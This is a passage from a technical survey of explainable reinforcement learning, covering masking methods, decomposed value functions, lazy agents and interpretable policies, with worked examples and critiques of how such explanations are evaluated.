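In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues had already tested PPOMask, a mask that maximises the return, on four poorly trained agents. The agents for Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough came from halfway through training, and the one for Kick-And-Defend was the weakest of three published kickers. The table shows how much each mask changed the return.

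| Game | Matching the return (StateMask) | Maximising it (PPOMask) |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Breakthrough | 12.89% | 28.57% |

PPOMask also had lower fidelity. Cheng and colleagues explain that it replaces the agent's actions at steps that contributed to a loss and so turns some losses into wins, as in the game with the sign. RICE may have the same problem, since it adds the bonus in a slightly different place but otherwise has the same goal. The good results in the RICE paper don't necessarily contradict this, because the agents there had trained until they stopped improving and may have had fewer states in which a random action would help.

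Matching the return reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In the game with the sign, replacing every press at step 3 when the sign appears would raise the overall win rate from 82% to 90%, which StateMask penalises. But the mask could also replace one press in nine at step 3 of the ordinary games, which would bring the rate back to 82% and the difference to zero. Because of the bonus, this solution scores higher than leaving step 3 unmasked. The effects of helpful and harmful actions can cancel between episodes as well as within one, because η is an average over all games.

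RICE's theorem assumes that a random action never helps, and it gives a simple way to test this. If the masked agent clearly gets a higher average return than the original over many games, a random action must help in at least one state. A lower return doesn't confirm the assumption, because harmful replacements may outweigh helpful ones. The steps where replacement raises the return are worth listing separately, because they may be mistakes by the agent. A single score between 0 and 1 can't distinguish them from steps that don't matter.

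### Masks for several agents

When several agents act together, StateMask trains a separate mask for each while the other agents follow their usual policies. This can miss steps where agents share responsibility for the outcome. If either of two defenders can stop an attack alone, randomising one defender's actions doesn't change the outcome, so both masks will rate the step as unimportant, even though randomising both defenders' actions would change it.

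*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) aims to find such jointly critical states. Each agent has a mask that outputs a number *m* between 0 and 1. If *m* is above a threshold τ, usually 0.5, the agent follows its policy; otherwise it acts at random. The agents share a list of states their masks have identified, and each uses it to explore states the others haven't covered.

The stated training objective has a serious gap. The aim is to keep the masked return close to the original, but the loss for the mask is

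$$L = \big(\mathbb{E}[m_t] - \tau\big)^2 ,$$

which contains no reward at all. In the button game with τ = 0.5, the mask values (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both have an average of 0.5 and a loss of zero, although the first randomises the only press that counts. The pseudocode says to add terms for preserving the reward and for the KL divergence, without giving formulas, and the appendix says that the experiments used the KL divergence only as a diagnostic. The paper also describes the shared list inconsistently, as the states where agents acted at random in one place and as the critical states in another.

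MAGIC-MASK trains the policies together with the masks, so it doesn't explain an agent that already exists. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the agents can share experience but can't be jointly responsible for a result.

Maliha and Hougen report that randomising the steps MAGIC-MASK identified as critical reduced the reward by 15.0% to 16.2% in four environments, compared with 11.6% to 12.4% for StateMask. They describe this as the smallest drop, but their table shows that it is the largest, and a larger drop is better in this test. Other figures are harder to accept, because StateMask has the same KL divergence (0.12) and agreement between agents (0.78) in all four environments, which range from card games to motorway driving. The final reward in Pong is 22.5, but a player can't score more than 21 in the standard game. Until someone clarifies the loss and repeats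 the experiments, the paper is better evidence that masks for several agents are needed than that MAGIC-MASK works.

### Importance for a stated outcome

Masks measure how much each step matters to the return, but an analyst may care about something else, such as why a car left the road. History eXplanation based on Predicates (HXP) lets the analyst choose a *predicate*, a statement that is true or false of a state. It then scores each action in a recorded episode by how much choosing it affects the probability that the predicate comes true.

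In the button game with the predicate "the lamp is lit", pressing green at step 3 makes the probability that the lamp is lit 1, and pressing red makes it 0. The presses at steps 1 and 2 leave it at 0.9, and the press at step 4 comes too late to affect it. If the state also recorded earlier presses and the predicate were "every press was green", all four presses would matter, since a single red press would make the predicate false. Both answers are correct because they concern different outcomes. HXP makes the target outcome explicit. Its scores compare particular actions, so they can in principle show whether an action helped or hurt.

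Calculating exact scores requires the environment's transition probabilities. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. If every action can lead to three different states, there are about 3.5 billion ways to continue for 20 steps. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, state that the calculation is #W[1]-hard, which means that no algorithm is likely to avoid this kind of growth in general. For long episodes, HXP therefore has to approximate the scores, which lowers their quality.

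Their alternative, Backward-HXP, starts at the end of the episode and redefines the predicate as it works towards the beginning. It can therefore measure how an early action affected an intermediate condition that mattered later, rather than how it affected the final outcome. Saulières and colleagues report that this lets them summarise long episodes without approximating the scores.

An action that is important for an intermediate condition may have little effect on the final outcome. Suppose ten conditions form a chain in which each affects later ones only through the next, and raises the probability of the next by 0.8. The first raises the probability of the tenth by only 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13. An analyst with a simulator can measure the overall effect by replacing the earliest action in the chain and counting how often the final outcome still occurs.

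## Building a policy that explains itself

Masks, return predictors and value-based scores all leave the trained agent unchanged. Someone who can train or retrain the agent can instead change how it makes decisions, so that each decision comes with an explanation. Many agents choose the action with the highest *Q*, a single number that doesn't show what the agent predicts will happen. Several designs therefore compute *Q* from parts that a person can read, and the agent uses those same parts to choose its action.

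### Splitting a value by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, *Q* is 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The two values are close, but the first represents a single large reward at the end and the second a series of small rewards that starts almost at once.

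Temporal reward decomposition replaces the single value with a vector. It holds the next *N* expected rewards and a last entry for everything that comes later:

$$\mathbf q(s,a)=\Big(\mathbb E[R_t],\ \mathbb E[\gamma R_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \mathbb E[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big).$$

The expectations depend on *s* and *a* in the same way as *Q*. With *N* = 4, the drone's vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down.

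The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the entries add up to the ordinary value:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i(s,a) = Q(s,a).$$

The agent picks the action whose entries have the largest sum, so the vector is part of the decision. Many vectors sum to the same *Q*, so *Q* alone doesn't determine the vector. Training on the sum alone fails for the same reason. Towers and colleagues tried it and found that the entries did not converge to the right values.

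They train each entry on its own target instead. Suppose the agent receives *R*ₜ and reaches state *s*′, where *a*′ is the action with the largest sum. The reward that lies *i* − 1 steps ahead of *s*′ lies *i* steps ahead of *s*, so the vector at *s*′ moves along by one place and shrinks by the discount factor:

$$y_0=R_t,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a')\ \ (0<i<N),\qquad y_N=\gamma\big[q_{N-1}(s',a')+q_N(s',a')\big].$$

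Training minimises the squared difference between each entry and its target. If the episode ends at *s*′, every target after *y*₀ is zero.

Take *N* = 3 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that the agent has just earned 1 point, will earn another in two steps and a third in four steps. Seen from *s*′, the remaining points are one and three steps away:

| Entry | Vector at *s*′ | Target at *s* |
|---|---|---|
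| Reward now | 0 | 1 |
| One step ahead | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Two steps ahead | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Everything later | 0.729 | 0.9 × (0 + 0.729) = 0.656 |
| Sum | 1.629 | 2.466 |

The ordinary *Q*-learning target gives the same total, since 1 + 0.9 × 1.629 = 2.466. A network trained only on this total could just as well output (2.466, 0, 0, 0).

The vector shows when a reward will arrive, not which step earns it. In the button game without discounting, the vector at step 1 with *N* = 3 is (0, 0, 0, 0.9) for either button. It places the reward at step 4, where the press has no effect. To find that step 3 earns the reward, an analyst still has to compare the two buttons' vectors at each step. They differ only at step 3, where the vector is (0, 1, 0, 0) for green and (0, 0, 0, 0) for red.

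Long episodes would need long vectors, so an entry can also cover several steps. If each entry covers two steps, the drone's vectors become (0, 0, 3.26) and (0.95, 1.76, 0.81), which are shorter but less exact about timing.

Towers and colleagues started from published Atari agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates *Q*. A new agent with the vector output learned from the old agent's recorded experience and imitated its choices, then played for 4 million steps itself. One run took about seven hours on a single graphics processor. Training ran at 248 steps per second, compared with 274 for ordinary DQN, partly because the old agent also had to process every state.

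The results make some behaviour easier to follow. In Space Invaders the predicted reward peaks every 8 or 9 steps, and in Breakout about every 15 steps. Rewards in these games count as either 0 or 1 during training, so each undiscounted entry can also be read as the probability of scoring at that step. In one Space Invaders state, the agent predicted a high probability of scoring 6 and 15 steps ahead, while its later predictions were spread over several steps. In Seaquest, the predictions for "fire" and "do nothing" differed by one spike in each direction and then matched, so waiting would only delay the reward.

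Towers and colleagues compared the retrained agents' *Q*-values with those of the old agents and found them close. This comparison tests only the sums of the predicted rewards, not their timing. An analyst who relies on the timing should also run the agent from the same state many times and average the reward at each step.

### Predicting events at each future step

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, extend this idea from rewards to any outcome that a user can define. For an outcome function *o*, the prediction for *h* steps ahead is

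$$O_h(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big].$$

If *o* is the reward, the discounted predictions add up to *Q*. If *o* is 1 when some event occurs and 0 otherwise, *O*ₕ is the probability of the event at that step.

They tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger before its fuel runs out. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even the one in ten that fails because of traffic. With 10 units in the tank, the predictions showed a pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they showed refuelling first and a pickup no earlier than step 18. A user can read the policy's threshold for refuelling from this difference.

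The method also compares actions. In one state the policy moved south, despite a predicted probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. The predictions for moving east showed a comparable risk, a longer route and the cost of refuelling. However, the probabilities for different steps are separate, so they don't show which events occur in the same episode. A user has to work out from the rules that a likely failure at step 6 and a likely drop-off at step 7 can't both happen.

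Unlike temporal reward decomposition, this method trains a separate model to predict the results of a finished policy. The policy doesn't use these predictions, so the agent can stay as it is, but the explanation can be wrong even when the agent acts well.

The separate model learns *W*ₕ, the discounted total of the outcome from now until *h* steps ahead, and recovers the individual predictions by subtraction:

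$$O_h=\frac{W_h-W_{h-1}}{\gamma^h}.$$

Ruggeri and colleagues justify this indirect method by saying that learning *O*ₕ directly would require recordings made by the policy itself. That claim seems too strong. For *h* ≥ 1, *O*ₕ(*s*, *a*) is the average of *O*ₕ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′), with *a*′ drawn from the policy, and a model can learn this from any policy's recordings as long as they cover enough states and actions. Towers and colleagues' shifted target does the same for rewards. Learning *O*ₕ directly would also avoid dividing by γʰ, which magnifies an error in the difference about 21 times when γ = 0.9 and *h* = 29.

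The taxi's world is small enough to compute the true probabilities. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions that the policy takes and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions that it doesn't take. Comparing a chosen action with an alternative requires both kinds of prediction, and a user can't tell which ones are far off.

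### Splitting a value by component

Designers often build a reward from several terms. The taxi earns 10 points for a pickup and 20 for a drop-off, and loses 1 point per move and 100 for running out of fuel or trying something impossible. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed keeping such terms apart to explain an agent's choices. If the reward is *r* = *r*₁ + … + *r*_K, the value splits in the same way:

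$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_k(s,a).$$

The drone's reward, for example, has a coin component and a treasure component:

| Action | Coins | Treasure | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 3.52 | 0 | 3.52 |

An agent that adds up the components and takes the action with the highest total uses them in its decision. To train them correctly, each component has to assume the same future behaviour. Its target is

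$$y_k=r_k+\gamma\,Q_k(s',a'),$$

where *a*′ is the best action according to the *total*. Suppose the agent can next take either a coin or a battery, each worth 1 point, but not both. If each component assumed its own best action, both would predict 1 point and the total would be 2, although the agent can earn only 1.

Ruggeri and colleagues combine the two splits for the taxi, so that every future step has a separate number for each source of reward. This shows both when the rewards arrive, which the drone's table leaves out, and what they are for, which the time vector leaves out. When the taxi had 10 units of fuel, the numbers showed a possible penalty around step 10 if traffic delayed it. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants the taxi to refuel even with 10 units could use this to adjust the penalty.

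Component-wise decomposition helps only if the reward has meaningful parts, so it doesn't help in the button game, where the only reward is for a correct press.

### Values built from named features

When the reward itself is uninformative, a designer can choose other quantities for the agent to predict. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, use features such as a spacecraft's speed, its tilt and whether it lands safely. For each feature, a network predicts the discounted total that will build up if the agent takes an action and then follows its policy. This prediction is a generalized value function, computed like *Q* but with the feature in place of the reward. A second network *C* combines the predictions into the value that determines the agent's choice:

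$$Q(s,a)=C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big).$$

The feature network learns only to predict the features, and the combining network learns to estimate *Q* from the feature network's outputs. Errors in *Q* can't change the feature network, so training can't turn a number labelled "speed" into a different quantity that predicts the return better.

To explain why the agent prefers action *a* to action *b*, Lin and colleagues divide the difference in value among the features:

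$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\big[Q_{F,i}(s,a)-Q_{F,i}(s,b)\big].$$

If *C* is a weighted sum, the θᵢ are its weights. Otherwise they come from integrated gradients, with the less preferred action as the baseline. The terms add up to the whole difference, a property Lin and colleagues call soundness.

With many features the list becomes too long, so they also report a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of favourable terms that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. Suppose the terms are +5 for landing, +3 for speed, +1 for tilt and −4 for fuel. Landing alone outweighs the fuel term, so it is the whole explanation. In one state of the game Lunar Lander, landing was also enough to explain why the agent preferred its main engine to its left one.

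An explanation can be sound even when the agent is wrong, which makes it useful for finding mistakes. In CartPole, one agent pushed the cart left when it was close to the right edge, and the largest term was the cart's position, as it should be. In the mirror image of this state, the agent also pushed left, towards the nearby edge. The terms showed that the agent gave too much weight to the pole's angle, and Lin and colleagues suspect that it had rarely been in such states during training.

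The same kind of explanation revealed a flaw in an agent that played a more complex game, Tug of War, which the researchers built inside StarCraft II. In this game, two players send units along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. The agent lost a game to an attack in the bottom lane, although it had enough money to defend itself. The explanation showed that the agent overvalued the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. It had trained against a single opponent and had probably never lost to such an attack.

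The method explains what the agent relies on, which may not be what matters in the game. In the button game, let the two features be "green at step 3" and "lamp lit at step 4". At step 3, each feature's predicted total is 1 if the agent presses green and 0 if it presses red, so *C* can use either feature. If it uses the lamp, the explanation will be, correctly, that the agent pressed green because of the lamp. Return predictors have the same ambiguity, but it is less harmful here because lighting the lamp is at least a real effect of the press.

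Ruggeri and colleagues say that people often prefer explanations that contrast an action with an alternative, but these may not be easier to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study comparing complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a policy the user already knows. Complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. The study contrasted whole policies rather than two actions in one state, so it doesn't refute Lin and colleagues' approach. But it is a reason to test such explanations on users, which Lin and colleagues left for later work.

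### Paying to act

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) identifies important steps from the agent's behaviour rather than from its predictions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) The agent has one additional action, the lazy action, which leaves the choice to a fixed *default policy*. Every other action carries a penalty η, so a well-trained agent takes control only where the benefit of its own choice outweighs the penalty.

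The rule for when to take control follows from comparing two values. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking control with action *a*, including the penalty for this step and for any later ones. The lazy action leads to the same average future as an action drawn from the default policy π̄, but without the penalty for this step. Its value is therefore

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\eta .$$

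Taking control is better if max *Q*(*s*, *a*) exceeds this, which means

$$G(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]>\eta .$$

Jacq and colleagues call *G* the *lazy gap*. One corollary in their paper reverses the condition, assigning the lazy action to gaps above η, but their proof gives the condition as stated here.

In the button game, let the default policy choose its button by a coin flip and let η be below 0.5. The best plan is to take control at step 3 and nowhere else, so an agent that pays to act at step 1 or 2 will have to pay again at step 3:

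| Step | *Q* of green | *Q* of red | Average over both | Lazy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 − 2η | 1 − 2η | 1 − 2η | 0 |
| 3 | 1 − η | −η | 0.5 − η | 0.5 |
| 4, lamp lit | 1 − η | 1 − η | 1 − η | 0 |
| 4, lamp dark | −η | −η | −η | 0 |

The agent incurs the penalty η once, presses green at step 3 and wins every game. If η were above 0.5, it would never take control and would win half its games.

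When the default is a coin flip, the gap has the same form as Huang and colleagues' score for critical states, which is the best *Q* minus the average *Q*. The lazy agent also acts on this gap. Unlike the ordinary button agent, it behaves randomly wherever its choice doesn't matter, so an observer can see the critical step without access to *Q*.

The gap depends on the default policy. If the default is the old agent, which presses green with probability 0.9, the gap at step 3 shrinks to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the default always presses green, the gap is zero everywhere, although step 3 still decides the game. Jacq and colleagues therefore say that the marked steps explain the difference in performance between the default policy and the new one. They also say that their method doesn't answer "why" questions.

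Even with a random default, the marks can miss a decisive step. Suppose the agent wins if the press at either step 2 or step 3 is green, and the state at step 3 shows the earlier press. Taking control at step 2 guarantees a win with a penalty of η. If the agent instead leaves step 2 to the coin flip, it wins half the games without a penalty and can take control at step 3 in the other half. The average penalty is then η/2, so the agent will always wait. In half the episodes, a lucky press at step 2 wins the game and no step is marked.

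The agent may have been waiting in this way in Breakout, where it took control only moments before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it took control while preparing to throw and left the rest to chance, since nothing it does can affect the ball once it is rolling. In a small maze with a key, a door and a treasure, a higher penalty reduced the marked states to the passages between rooms and the area around the goal. The gap between best and worst *Q* was less useful there because it mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure.

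The size of the penalty has to be chosen carefully. In a version of the maze with a small, easily reached reward, ordinary *Q*-learning mostly settled for that reward. With η = 0.03, the agent kept exploring at random and eventually found the treasure, but with η = 0.05 it never took control.

### Trees, programs and prototypes

The designs above make the agent's predictions readable, but neural networks still produce them. Other policies have a form that a person can read in full.

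In a decision tree, each internal node tests the state and each leaf names an action. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) uses trees whose tests are linear thresholds and measures a policy's complexity by the depth of its tree. A leaf can also contain a loop, which changes one coordinate by a fixed amount while a condition holds. In an obstacle-free maze with the goal at (5, 3), a single test would be enough. If *x* < 5, the agent would increase *x* until it reaches 5, and otherwise it would increase *y* until it reaches 3. The agent can go straight from one leaf to the next, without returning to the top of the tree after each move.

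The paper claims in its title that such policies lose no accuracy in mazes. This is plausible where a few coordinates describe the whole state, but it is weak evidence that the same holds for games played from screen images, where a test on one pixel means almost nothing. Deeper trees are also harder to read. A tree of depth 10 needs only ten tests to explain one action, but it can have 1,024 leaves, and someone checking the whole policy has to read them all.

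A program can add arithmetic and memory to such rules. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write small control programs for a system of four connected water tanks, to compare with a trained neural policy. One is an on-off controller, which switches a pump between two voltages depending on the state. An engineer can read such a program and predict what it will do in any state. The program is a self-explaining policy only if it controls the pump itself, and is a surrogate if it just imitates a neural network that controls the pump.

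A prototype policy stores a small number of example states, each with an action, and acts according to the examples that most resemble the current state. A driving policy might brake because the scene resembles a stored picture of a red light. The example is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the user why it matched. A neural network usually measures the resemblance, and it may have matched the two pictures because both show a wet road, not because both show a red light.

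All three forms explain why the agent chose an action, but by themselves they don't explain the return. The maze policy above, for example, doesn't show whether one wrong turn would delay the agent by two steps or make it fail the episode.

### Putting decomposed values into words

A plot of 40 expected rewards, split into several components, is hard to read for anyone who doesn't work with reinforcement learning. TalkToAgent lets an engineer ask questions about a trained agent in ordinary language. It uses five language-model agents. A coordinator chooses the method that suits the question, an explainer describes the resulting plot, and a coder writes any program the method needs. An evaluator checks whether the program does what the user asked, and a debugger helps the coder correct errors.

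For a question about expected outcomes, the system splits the value by component and by time:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{t,k}\Big].$$

The coder rewrites the reward function so that it returns its terms separately. For the tanks, these terms are the errors in two water levels and a small penalty for abrupt changes in pump voltage. A simulator then runs the episode forward from the action in question, and the system plots each term at each future step. In one example, the explanation was that the agent first reduced the error in the second tank and then both errors together.

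Kim and colleagues use simulation because it works without retraining the agent. The plots therefore show what happens when the policy runs, not the agent's own estimate of *Q*. They also follow only the most probable future, which Ruggeri and colleagues criticise because it can leave out a large share of the possible outcomes in a random environment. This agent's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward 20 steps ahead counts for only 12% of its size, and later parts of the plot help little in explaining why the agent chose its action.

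Users can also ask what would have happened otherwise. They can fix a pump's voltage for a period, replace the policy with a program, or ask for "more conservative" behaviour. The system translates such a phrase into a number α and computes new actions from the old ones:

$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\big(a_t^{\text{old}}-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big).$$

If the old voltage jumps from 2 to 4, with α = 0.3 the new voltage goes to 2.6, 3.02 and 3.31 over the next three steps. In one test, a user asked for the opposite of the agent's behaviour because the level in the first tank had briefly moved away from its goal. The simulation showed that the opposite action would help the first tank immediately but disturb the second and make control worse overall.

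On 90 questions, the coordinator chose the right method 97.5% of the time using GPT-4.1 when its instructions included a few examples, and 96.6% without them. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 88.7% and 85.0%. These figures measure only whether the system ran the right analysis, and it can still describe the result incorrectly. Kim and colleagues judged the written explanations by examining examples from this one tank system, without a user study.

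The generated code can also introduce errors. A simple safeguard is to check that the separate reward terms add up to the original reward. This would catch a missing term but not swapped labels. If the coder confused the first tank with the second, the sum would still be right, but the explanation would name the wrong tank.

### Retraining or explaining the existing agent

The usual objection to building interpretability in is that it makes the agent worse. In the published comparisons, it mostly didn't:

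| Design | Task | Result compared with ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal reward decomposition | Breakout | 399.0 against 386.9 |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Space Invaders | 1,444 against 1,324 |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Ms. Pacman | 2,756 against 2,433 |
| Embedded self-predictions | CartPole, Lunar Lander | no significant difference |
| Embedded self-predictions, 17 features | Tug of War | equal or better, winning nearly every game |
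| Lazy agent | Gravitar | almost 100% of the score, in control for under 10% of steps |
| Lazy agent | Zaxxon | 80% of the score, in control for under 30% of steps |
| Lazy agent | Frostbite | 200% of the score with low penalties |

The scores above DQN's don't show that readable agents are better. The agents with decomposed rewards learned from the old agents and then trained further, and their scores in the table come from a single training run. The lazy agent's results are among the best from six penalties, each averaged over three runs, and its gain in Frostbite probably comes from better exploration. The results for embedded self-predictions are the most reliable, with ten runs per agent. In Tug of War, an ordinary network with the same 17-number bottleneck but no named features to predict failed to learn at all, so the features evidently helped.

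DQN dates from 2015, however, and all of these tasks are games or simple control problems. The results show that a moderately strong agent can become more readable with little loss of performance. Whether this holds for a much stronger agent is an open question, and retraining one could take far longer than the seven hours that an Atari agent needed.

The better argument for building the explanation in is that the agent uses it to choose its actions. If an agent chooses by adding up four components, those components show how it compared its actions, whereas a separate model of the agent could get this wrong. But the components may be poor predictions of what will happen, as in the lost game of Tug of War, and nobody can interpret how the neural network computes them. Of the policies described here, only small trees and programs fully meet Rudin's demand for models that are interpretable from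 the start.

Retraining also replaces the policy that needed explaining. Suppose a company has tested a robot controller for a year and wants to know why it failed last week. A retrained controller with readable values might never have failed in that situation, and its explanation wouldn't account for the old one's failure. The company would also have to repeat the year of tests before using the new controller. It would do better to keep the old one and explain it with temporal policy decomposition, a mask or a surrogate such as EDGE.

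A team that is still designing its agent gives up less by making it self-explaining. If the reward already consists of several terms, keeping them apart requires only a few more network outputs and no new features. Embedded self-predictions require someone to choose the features, which Lin and colleagues argue is often reasonable because many applications already have suitable ones. A lazy agent needs only a default policy and a penalty, but if the default is random, the agent acts randomly wherever it estimates that its choice doesn't matter. That is harmless in Bowling, but on a real robot a wrong estimate could cause damage, so a cautious hand-written controller would be a safer default than a random one.

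## Testing whether the importance scores are right

Importance scores can look convincing and still be wrong. Researchers check them by asking five questions:

1. Does the model predict the returns of new episodes?
2. Does the explanation match the model?
3. Do the scores stay almost the same when the episode changes slightly?
4. Does changing the agent's actions at the critical steps change the return?
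5. Does the explanation help people?

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. Suppose three return predictors for the button game predict every result correctly. One relies on the press at step 3 and another on the lamp at step 4. The third works like EDGE with only its episode component. It predicts from a summary of the whole episode, but all its weight is on step 1.

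| Top-scoring step | Accuracy on new episodes | Accuracy from that step alone | Stable scores | Agent's win rate if a coin flip decides that press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the press that counts) | 100% | 100% | yes | 50% |
| 4 (the lamp) | 100% | 100% | yes | 90% |
| 1 (an irrelevant press) | 100% | 90% at best | yes | 90% |

Accuracy and stability are the same for all three models. Predicting the return from only the highest-scored step shows that the model with its weight on step 1 has the wrong scores, because the first press contains no information about the result. The other two models pass this test, including the one that relies on the lamp. Only changing the agent's presses shows that step 4 has no effect.

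### Predicting new episodes

Guo and colleagues tested each return predictor on episodes that weren't in its training data. For the win-or-loss games, the table shows how often each model predicted the right result.

| Game | Recurrent network | Attention | Rationale network | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 88.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
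| Kick-And-Defend | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The network that couldn't recognise losses has the low figure on Pong. On You-Shall-Not-Pass, the best and worst models differ by only 0.2 percentage points, or 4 of the 2,000 test episodes. The standard error at 99.2% accuracy is also about 0.2 points, so this ranking means very little. The gap on Kick-And-Defend is more substantial, with about 6 errors for EDGE and 34 for the attention network.

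How accurately a model predicts the return is a poor guide to the quality of its step scores. On Kick-And-Defend, the rationale network predicted slightly better than the attention network. But random actions at the 30 steps with the highest rationale scores lowered the kicker's win rate by only 7 points, compared with 41 points for the top 30 steps by attention score. On Pong, attention and EDGE were equally accurate, but the drop was 25 points for attention and 65 for EDGE.

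For games with continuous returns, Guo and colleagues report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the actual return. They write that EDGE had the lowest error on both games, but in their own Pendulum results its error was 0.009, higher than that of attention (0.005), RUDDER (0.006) and the recurrent network (0.008). Only the rationale network did worse, at 0.03. The figures come without error bars, so the differences among the best four may not matter much.

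On CartPole, EDGE's error was just 0.00007, and the next best was 0.006. That may reflect the agent more than the model. Cheng and colleagues tested a CartPole agent from the same developers and measured a discounted return of 99.34, with no variation between runs. With γ = 0.99, an agent that balances the pole for all 500 steps earns

$$\frac{1-0.99^{500}}{1-0.99} \approx 99.34 ,$$

so theirs apparently never dropped it. If the agent in the EDGE tests was equally reliable, almost all its episodes had the same return, and a model that ignored its input could have predicted them. A table of prediction errors should therefore include the error of a constant prediction.

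### Comparing the explanation with the model

The next test checks whether the model really uses the steps that the explanation picks out. Guo and colleagues keep the *K* highest-scoring steps of an episode, set the inputs at all other steps to zero, and run the model again. If *F*ᵧ is the probability that the model gives to the true result, the score is

$$-\log F_y(E\odot x),$$

where *E* is 1 for the steps they keep and 0 for the rest. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, so lower is better. They call this measure explainability and use it with *K* set to 10, 20 and 30.

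EDGE scored best in most settings. The main exception was You-Shall-Not-Pass, where integrated gradients did better. Guo and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

The measure depends on the quality of both the explanation and the model, because it uses the true result rather than the model's prediction. Suppose the model wrongly gives the true result a probability of 0.1, and the explanation picks out exactly the steps behind this mistake. The model then gives the same 0.1 from those steps alone. The explanation describes the model perfectly but gets a poor score of 2.30. For continuous returns, Guo and colleagues instead use |*F*(*E* ⊙ *x*) − *F*(*x*)|, which avoids this problem by comparing the two predictions directly.

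Setting an input to zero doesn't always remove its information. If the data record a green press as 1 and a red press as 0, deleting a red press changes nothing. So in a lost button game, the model would correctly predict a loss even if the explanation left out step 3, which lost the game. Deleting most of an episode also produces inputs that could not occur in a real game. Guo and colleagues accept this because the test concerns only the model, but a model's response to such inputs may have little to do with how it treats real episodes.

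They also found that some explanations that scored well on this test did worse when they changed the agent's actions. The model that relies on the lamp is one example.

### Stability under small changes

An explanation that changes completely when one joint angle shifts by a fraction of a degree is hard to trust. Guo and colleagues measure this by adding a small random disturbance ε to the episode and dividing the change in the scores by the size of the disturbance:

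$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\!\left[\frac{\lVert E(x+\varepsilon)-E(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert \varepsilon\rVert_2}\right].$$

They average over ten disturbances per episode, with a standard deviation of 5% of the largest range of the input values. They don't disturb discrete actions, because those can't be changed by a small amount.

EDGE scored 0, the best possible value, on all five games, but it was guaranteed to because its weights are the same for every episode. A list of random numbers reused for every episode would also score 0. The variant of EDGE whose weights depend on the episode was less stable.

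Perfectly stable importance scores can be wrong. In the button game with a sign, for example, the correct scores have to change when the sign does.

Refitting the model from different random starting points is a more informative test, because fixed weights can fail it. But it still measures only consistency, and in the AIRS tests the most consistent method wasn't the most faithful.

### Replaying an episode with random actions

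To find out whether a step matters in the game, someone has to change what the agent does there. Editing the recording isn't enough, because a different action leads to different states and different later actions. Guo and colleagues therefore replay the episode in the simulator:

1. Take the *K* steps with the highest scores and find the longest run of consecutive steps among them. Call its length *l*.
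2. Repeat the recorded actions up to the start of this run.
3. Take random actions for *l* steps.
4. Let the agent's policy finish the game, and record the change *d* in the return.

If the policy has a memory, it also receives the observations from the random stretch, so that the memory has no gap. The fidelity score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

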